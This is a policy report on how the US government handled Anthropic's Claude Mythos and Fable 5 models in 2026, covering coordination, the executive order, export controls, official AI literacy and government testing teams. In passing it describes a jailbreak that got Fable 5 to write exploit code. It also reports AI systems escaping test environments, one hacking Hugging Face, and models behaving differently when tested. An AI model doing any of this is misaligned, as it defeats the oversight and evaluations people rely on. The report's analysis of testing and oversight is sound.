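The Office of the National Cyber Director was an obvious alternative to the Treasury. Congress created it in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy from within the White House, and early reports named its director, Sean Cairncross, as the leader of the response. But the office has only 85 staff and few powers of its own, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). Its influence depends largely on whether the president trusts the director. Cairncross told the Senate that he had no technical background in cyber, although several security professionals, including a former national cyber director, endorsed him.

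*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Its sources were anonymous officials and others familiar with the dispute, some of whom may have wanted one side to win.

Bessent brought urgency and good contacts with the banks, but it is less clear that the Treasury had the right staff. An industry source told Axios that the Treasury's expertise in finding flaws in AI models was not obvious. Horizon is an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices. Its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* found little public information about which Treasury office would do the work.

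Horizon also notes that, according to press reports, the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting the executive order that followed. This is surprising, given the NSC's usual role in a security emergency. It may be partly because the cyber director's office was already responsible for coordinating cyber policy. Marco Rubio was also serving as both secretary of state and acting National Security Advisor, which left less time for either job. And since Wiles and Bessent were dealing with Anthropic directly, there may have been little demand for another coordinator. But NSC meetings are private, so the staff may have done more than reporters knew.

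### The executive order and NSPM-11

By 20 May, the White House had a draft order and had invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The draft asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in.

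David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) reports that he passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies down and help China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump around that time. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew beforehand that the president would postpone the order.

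The reported objections concerned regulation and competition with China, and nobody is said to have brought new evidence about what Mythos could do. Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that develop AI models, so they had an interest in the outcome. They may still have been right about the harm a three-month wait would do. But the president heard their objections hours before a ceremony, too late for government specialists to examine them.

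Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The main change cut the access period from 90 days to 30, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Dozens of companies had Mythos while CISA was still waiting for it. Under the order, agencies could access the next such model before those companies did, but only if its developer agreed.

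The published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary access scheme. That deadline was almost four months after Anthropic's announcement.

The memorandum NSPM-11 followed on 5 June. In it, the White House told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models faster, to close the gap between what the public and their own staff could use. It also told them to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depended on. That instruction seems to have been prompted more by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic than by Mythos's ability to find software flaws. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell in September or early October, including the one for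 starting work on a reserve of outside AI experts.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Within days, the Commerce Department used export controls, which neither document had mentioned, against two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad or shares them with foreigners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

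| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns Bessent that users could bypass the models' safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes a licence requirement, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
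| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The administration was already suspicious of Anthropic. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation which the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without needing to be threatened.

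The two sides also disagreed about the jailbreak. An administration official said Anthropic knew one was possible and released the model anyway, and another source said the company at first refused to act. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive applied to every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

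Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the measure was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, under a power meant for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

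Export controls were also a poor match for the problem, because a ban on foreign users would not have stopped an American criminal from using a jailbreak. The letter removed that risk only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The president had also signed an order in June, ten days before the letter, stating that its review scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce was relying on a different law, so there was no direct legal contradiction, but a developer reading the order would not have expected the letter.

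The most useful technical evidence came after the decision. Anthropic tested several older or less capable models and found that they could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the centre's opinion comes from the company's own account. But comparing the results with other models was the right test, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only unlocks what anyone can get elsewhere.

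Officials might have been able to get that comparison sooner. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so some government staff probably knew them well. It is unclear whether anyone consulted them between Jassy's call on Thursday and the letter on Friday. A source told Axios that the government had hastily used "a blunt instrument" when it needed a more precise one.

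Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Commerce then dropped the licence requirement entirely. Anthropic pointed out that governments still had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Officials in the European exercises had lacked a similar threshold.

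### Improvisation or dependence on the company

The whole episode can be seen as improvisation that worked. Anthropic warned officials early and did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and major banks heard about the risk on the day of the announcement. Organisations with access used the model to find flaws in their own networks. Within two months, the president had signed two directives. The export controls were clumsy, but even they ended with the models back in use and closer cooperation on testing.

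However, Anthropic had decided when to warn the government and which organisations would get the model first. CSIS concludes that AI developers, not the government, were setting the pace of both the technology and the policy debate. Restricting Mythos could also help only for a limited time. OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities to selected users, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that experts expected other developers, including some in China, to have such capabilities soon if they did not already. CISA did not have the model for about two months of that time.

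The timing supports the less flattering interpretation. In April, officials had a detailed warning from the people who knew the model best, and they took eight weeks to produce an order. In June, they acted in about a day on a disputed report from another company. An order covering a whole industry takes longer to write than a letter to one company, but the government also did less to check the June report before acting on it.

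Even a more favourable assessment of the response to Mythos would be weak evidence of how the government would handle a sudden crisis. Anthropic had long argued for stronger AI regulation and wanted officials to take the model seriously. The warnings may also have helped the company politically. One US official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". A developer that expected to lose customers or face an investigation after warning officials might have delayed the warning or not given one.

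The episode also lacked most of the difficulties of an AI crisis. Officials did not have to work out who was behind an attack or stop a model that was spreading by itself. The export controls came closer to an emergency, but the government knew which company to contact, and Anthropic complied the same day even though it thought the order was wrong. If a foreign developer had published a similar model for anyone to download, the Commerce Department could not have taken it offline by sending a letter.

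## How well officials understand AI and how misunderstanding affects decisions

The officials who dealt with Claude Mythos had to judge what the model could do, how far to trust the tests behind Anthropic's claims, and what would happen if they restricted the model. Each judgement needs different knowledge. A congressional aide who uses a chatbot all day may never have read a test report. A statistician who can find the flaws in one may not know that shutting down a company's chatbot doesn't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

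### Who knows what

Specialists in a particular threat are usually the best judges of whether a model could pose it. Horizon rates the NSA's technical cyber staff among the strongest in government, and notes that the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories have deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The NSA could therefore check whether a model can break into networks, but it would probably need help from one of the laboratories to check whether the model can design a biological virus.

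The people who know how to interpret an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, are mainly those who run such tests. In the US government, most of them work at the Commerce Department's testing centre and the NSA's AI Security Center.

Fewer officials seem to have practical experience of running or stopping large AI systems. The national laboratories operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and hosted the first frontier models in classified settings, but elsewhere in government the scale is much smaller. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), US Central Command acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips in 2025, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Pentagon with as much computing power for AI on classified networks. Commercial data centres built that year routinely had tens or hundreds of thousands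 of the same chips.

Most of the officials who make the decisions work in other offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order, but Horizon reports that some of the office's AI staff had left in the preceding weeks.

### What audits and surveys have measured

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, draws on interviews with officials at five agencies and a detailed review of 13 AI purchases. Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to speed up benefit decisions struggled to work out how to compare vendors' proposals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency needed data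 scientists and cybersecurity experts to oversee a system that detects unusual network activity, and the shortage delayed the agency's work.

GAO also found that agencies lost knowledge. Disaster officials discovered that a model for assessing damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but they did not write this down, so colleagues elsewhere who use the same contract may have to rediscover it. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, so they show what kinds of problem occur but not how common those problems are.

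Job advertisements give a broader but cruder measure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that just under 3 percent of the 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The share reached about 8 percent in 2024, but agencies have advertised only 160 full-time AI jobs since the start of 2025. Some agencies also lost staff. According to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026), the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 people in 2025, and GAO found that the IRS had no strategy for filling the gaps in its AI skills. These figures miss people who know about AI but whose job titles do not mention it.

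Surveys mostly measure how much officials use AI. The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and six in ten said they used it at least once a day. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) emphasizes that 27 percent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which combines survey answers from 2022 and 2023, reports that 54 percent of local officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. These officials were rating themselves, and much of the technology they would now have to make decisions about did not exist at the time.

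Noveck (2025) told a House committee that expertise at Congress's research and audit agencies had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. A trainer from the POPVOX Foundation, which teaches congressional offices about AI, told AEI, a Washington think tank, that some staff are very comfortable with AI tools and others have never used them.

Policymakers in other countries get expert advice on AI in different ways. Germany kept a parliamentary office for assessing technology, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Canada has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers. But the existence of these bodies does not show how well ministers understand their advice.

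None of these audits and surveys tested what officials know, so they cannot show whether a cabinet secretary could tell a strong evaluation from a weak one or knows what shutting down a model involves.

### How a misunderstanding changes a decision

Officials who do not know what existing models can do have nothing to compare a company's claims with. They may mistake an old ability for a new danger, as the Commerce Department perhaps did with the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. The opposite mistake would have been to dismiss the first warnings about Mythos as marketing because Anthropic benefited from the attention.

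One way officials can check a company's claim about its AI is to test the model on material the company has not seen. The White House budget office already recommends this when agencies buy AI, according to GAO. In an emergency, officials could give the model a copy of a government network with flaws that only government staff know about. If the model found them within hours, officials would have much less need to rely on the word of a company that has an interest in being believed.

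Officials without independent advice may learn about AI from the companies themselves. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill this gap in Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also earns its money from the sales that Congress wants to regulate. Even an accurate briefing can omit a fact that would have changed a legislator's mind.

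Misunderstanding also affects how much time officials think they have. RAND's players disagreed about this partly because they defined AGI differently, but the usual pace of government can also mislead officials. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that some contracts take two years to award. Someone used to that timetable may treat a six-month-old briefing as current, although competitors may have matched the model it describes. Officials may also skip a two-day test because they believe every AI emergency unfolds in hours.

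Other officials may understand the danger correctly but choose measures that cannot work or are too broad. A court order against a developer can close its service, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An official who does not know that a provider can close a single customer's account might ask it to cut power to a whole data centre, including the servers that run hospital records.

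### What a test result means

Suppose that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and that 2 percent of all models are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any imperfect test. Out of 1,000 models, the test would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
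| All models | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

If the test flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25 percent. The test catches most dangerous models, but safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

An official who sees "80 percent" in a briefing may think it is the chance that the flagged model is dangerous. That official might tell the president that the company has almost certainly built something dangerous, order an indefinite shutdown and warn allies. Someone who knew that the chance was actually 25 percent would be more likely to restrict the model for a few days, ask for a different test and avoid accusing anyone in public.

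Whether the difference changes the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and *C* the harm from shutting down a safe one. A shutdown is better than doing nothing if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. At 80 percent, a shutdown makes sense if *L* is more than a quarter of *C*. At 25 percent, *L* has to be more than three times *C*. If the model might help someone start a pandemic, both officials should probably shut it down. If the likely harm is modest and banks and hospitals depend on the model, the misreading could cause a harmful and needless shutdown.

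A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, the probability that a model that failed the first test is dangerous would rise to about 84 percent if it also failed the second, and fall to about 6 percent if it passed. Repeating the same questions would add much less, because the same errors would probably recur.

Officials also have to ask where the 2 percent figure came from. If 20 percent of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have an 80 percent chance of being dangerous. Nobody has a reliable figure for new frontier models, so testers would have to estimate one from what they know about the model and similar ones. Outside evidence of danger, such as an attack already under way, should raise the estimate. The catch rate is also uncertain, since a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Officials at the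 National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist, so decision-makers cannot simply learn what one standard score means.

### Trusting an AI tool too much or too little

In a crisis, officials may use AI to sort intelligence reports or identify an attacker. They may rely on it more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion).

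Both too much and too little trust in automated systems have contributed to deaths in military accidents. In 2003, errors in the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries, whose crews usually relied on the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

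Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the problem with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden. In most of these rounds, after they answered, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

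People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The chance of changing was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle of the scale, and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

The figures include switches after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance on AI and do not by themselves show that the most knowledgeable participants had better judgement. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there were also few real experts. Horowitz and Kahn point out that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior military staff. A cabinet member weighing a disputed intelligence assessment has more time, but usually cannot check the answer against a picture.

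A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested people closer to those who will make such decisions. In May 2025, it gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, for both human and AI advisers.

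This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task in the practice rounds, and the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. These figures probably exaggerate aversion to AI, because the study counted anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number expected if every easy round with AI advice was included. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from people who had already given the right answer.

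Neither experiment involved senior officials or groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the design of the tool and how accountable its users are, so the percentages would not carry over to a Principals Committee. The report's possible remedies include giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly and deliberately. Slow deliberation would be hard to protect in a crisis meeting, but a chair could at least ask members to write down their own view before seeing the tool's answer, as participants in both experiments had to do.

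### Courses and advisers

Courses are the simplest remedy, but many of the people who need them do not attend. Congress ordered AI training for federal procurement staff in 2022. Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's agenda, reports fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff. He proposes adding the course to the certification these staff already need.

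Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course might also turn cautious beginners into overconfident ones, although their experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. A course that showed a good model giving confident wrong answers would be safer than one that showed only impressive demonstrations, especially because first experiences with a system strongly influence how people use it later.

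In NSPM-11, the White House told the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary to develop and implement an AI curriculum by 3 October 2026. It must teach "relevant personnel" to use AI systems according to official guidance and to understand the capabilities, limitations and security implications of the most advanced ones. In an emergency, officials would also need to know how to read evaluations and shut systems down, but the memorandum mentions neither. It also does not require cabinet members to attend or anyone to check what participants have learned.

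It is also unclear whether the curriculum will reach the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5. The memorandum covers agencies that "serve a national security role" but does not mention Commerce.

A technical adviser in a senior official's office would be more useful in the first hours of a crisis. Few cabinet secretaries will remember how to work out what a flagged test means, but someone in the meeting has to ask how often the test flags safe models. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that legislators need a "broker" who can help them understand what they are not being told. Congress once had the Office of Technology Assessment for this, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years. It cost about $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office now does some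 of the same work.

Officials who have advisers still need some technical knowledge of their own, to notice when a decision depends on a technical question and to recognise when, for example, a cyber specialist is guessing about biology. Many people with the right skills also come from AI companies or hope to work for one, which may bias their advice.

### Learning by using AI

Officials who use AI themselves see it solve hard problems and make strange mistakes, which a briefing may not convey. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about health policy on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert who may not be entirely correct, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

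But people who use AI frequently may still use it carelessly. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the annual defence bill, including the line "Claude responded". Most staff interviewed for a Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, did not know the rules on using AI. Officials also learn little from a public chatbot about a model such as Mythos Preview, which most of them could not try, and nothing about how to stop such a model.

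The Congressional Research Service tested AI-written summaries of bills against its own standards, and fewer than 3 percent met them, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The low rate may reflect the tool or the standards more than the abilities of the best current models. Still, staff who have marked hundreds of AI summaries know what kinds of error to look for, and the service used the results to ask for specialist staff and a better model.

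### Whether government should adopt AI faster

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the government would be better prepared if it used more AI. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that an agency needs AI to keep up with the problems AI creates. If companies write software and move money much faster with AI, inspectors who read documents one by one will fall behind. Elected governments would also lose influence to companies and other groups that use AI better.

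Vaintrob's argument about crises is more persuasive. Pressure to use AI will probably keep growing, and an agency that has avoided AI may rush to adopt it after a disaster, with little time for testing or security. An agency that starts earlier can try a system on minor tasks, learn where it fails and train its staff. It can also negotiate with vendors before it badly needs their product.

Federal agencies have adopted more AI since Vaintrob wrote this in April 2025. Brookings counted more than 3,600 reported uses across 41 agencies in 2025, 69 percent more than the year before, though clearer reporting rules explain part of the increase. Over 85 percent of the deployed uses that agencies classed as high-impact lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Some of these gaps may be poor paperwork, but they suggest that agencies can adopt AI quickly without learning much about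 how it might fail.

Vaintrob concedes several objections. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could quietly influence its decisions, and an agency that depends on a company's model may be reluctant to regulate that company. Agencies might deploy unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous, and rivals might respond by speeding up their own programmes. Early success could also make officials less alert to the risks. Security is a practical obstacle too. Mahmood reports that attackers can take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in an ordinary email or web page that it reads.

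Civil liberties groups worry about how the government would use AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC dismisses NSPM-11's promises to respect constitutional rights as lip service. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that officials who delegate work to AI may lose the expertise to judge it, which makes the delegation hard to reverse. The study found that telling people about efficiency gains increased their trust in government, while awareness of such risks increased opposition to further use.

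For emergency planning, the loss of expertise is the most serious of these objections. An agency that had let its analysts go could not easily replace them if the model it relied on came under suspicion, or if the developer had to switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Vaintrob's own recommendations include backup systems and qualified staff who can step in when automation fails. Agencies could adopt AI quickly with those safeguards, but they would have to keep paying people to practise work that a machine normally does, and those jobs would be an obvious cut the next time budgets were reduced.

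## The government teams that test advanced AI

Officials who cannot judge a frontier model themselves have to rely on the few government staff who can test one. In the United States, most of these staff work for the Commerce Department's testing centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2026, the White House changed who was responsible for testing and who could see the results.

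### What testers need

Testers first need a version of the model with weaker safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testers cannot use it to learn what the model would do for someone who got around the refusals. After an incident, they would also need the exact version involved, because developers update their models often. American developers provide such access voluntarily, and a developer that expected lawsuits might want its lawyers to review each request.

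Testers also need suitable tests, which are slow to build. In February 2025 the Commerce centre announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The first product, a set of 600 questions called DualChem, appeared 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions cover chemistry useful for both legitimate work and weapons. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models that identified a question as possibly dangerous usually still answered it.

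An official cannot tell from a score of 67 percent whether a novice could make a nerve agent, because that also depends on equipment, materials and practical skill. But testers can compare a new model's score with it, provided that the new model has not seen the questions. A model can do well on a widely available test because it learned the answers in training, so Scale kept DualChem's data private. The Commerce centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also using exclusive data to grade models on a new platform, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. If a crisis involved a danger for which nobody had written a test, officials would get an improvised score with nothing to compare it to.

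Computing power limits how much a test can show. Suppose testers are looking for a rare behaviour, such as an AI agent trying to copy itself. If they run the agent 100 times and never see it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. (The upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.) If customers start the agent a million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 attempts a day. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt to lower the limit to one in 10,000, and a single run in which an agent attacks a practice network may take hours. Testers with only one day could complete far fewer runs, so they would have to report a much wider range. Even 30,000 runs could be misleading if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

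Testing a model can also cause an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed similar incidents. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of a test environment and onto the open internet, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Testers therefore need isolated computers to examine a suspect model, because an agency that hurriedly loaded it onto its ordinary network could make the emergency worse.

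Some tests also require staff with security clearances, which allow them to see classified information. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gives the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A tester without a clearance would not recognise that information. Clearances can take months, so a government cannot count on getting them for new testers during a crisis.

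Finally, test results have to reach officials who can act on them. When Commerce imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June, its testing centre had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Citing Politico, Transformer names seven officials who took part in the discussions, including the treasury and commerce secretaries and several White House aides, but not the centre's director, Chris Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the company had switched the models off.

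### The Commerce testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In 2024 it agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that earlier governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI secure, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

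Despite the new name, the centre kept testing models and published evaluations of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the administration's official term for AI.

The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it alongside his main job.

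On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Commerce had also renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days the centre deleted the announcement. The White House had asked it to, saying the announcement would conflict with the president's planned executive order, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Gold's sources said the White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

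In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, links the decision to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

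Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that publishing evaluations helps other researchers and warns businesses about insecure Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, asked why the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, which the administration's own AI plan had directed it to study. There is a reasonable case for withholding the details of how a model breaks into a network, but the centre could still publish its conclusions without them.

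The centre does not seem to have stopped publishing entirely. In July it and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The White House may have made an exception for Chinese models or for joint work, but it has not explained the rule. In November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

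The centre has roughly 30 staff. Its regular allocation is $10 million a year, and Transformer put its funding for 2026 at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan. A bill before the House would raise the figure to $20 million, and another, still in draft, would authorise $100 million. Transformer says the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. In July, Transformer identified Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety, but Gold's report in August described him as a former adviser. A team this small can lose much of its knowledge of a subject when one person leaves. It would also struggle to examine a dangerous model around the clock while continuing to review new ones.

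### The NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories

The NSA's AI Security Center is in the part of the agency that works with defence contractors and other companies on cybersecurity. According to Horizon, the NSA center works with the Commerce centre on evaluations. It also contributes to a new project on how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. The June memorandum NSPM-11 directs the NSA center to help willing AI companies protect their technology, for example by staging joint mock attacks and helping to vet staff.

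This work could save time in an emergency because NSA staff would already know the companies' engineers and security arrangements. However, the NSA would be testing models made by companies that it advises and whose products it uses. It might be reluctant to report a fault that would force it to give up a useful tool, although relying on the model would also give it a reason to look for faults.

The Energy Department's laboratories cover a wider range of dangers, and the three that work on nuclear weapons have classified facilities where secret tests could take place. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the department as one of the places that could evaluate how much AI helps people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

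The June executive order gives the Energy Department no role in testing commercial models, but NSPM-11 directs the department to help provide a "test range" for national security uses of AI. The department's laboratories are independently operated and work for several agencies and other clients. To get their help within hours, the government would need to decide beforehand who could interrupt their other work and who would pay.

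### The review of models before release

The order created a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks is above a set threshold. Officials set the threshold with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests whose contents are secret. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days.

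The White House's published order divides most of the work among three agencies. It does not specify who should manage the reviews, but Curi reported in October that they were happening in the Commerce Department.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Decide whether a model is above the threshold | The director of the NSA, after consulting CISA and White House officials |
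| Design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | The government and the developer together |
| Manage the reviews | The Commerce Department |

Commerce has a larger role than the order gives it. The May draft left the commerce secretary out of the officials to be consulted, and the signed version added the secretary only in that role. But Commerce already had testing agreements with the main developers, which probably made it the easiest place to run the reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all used the process by October.

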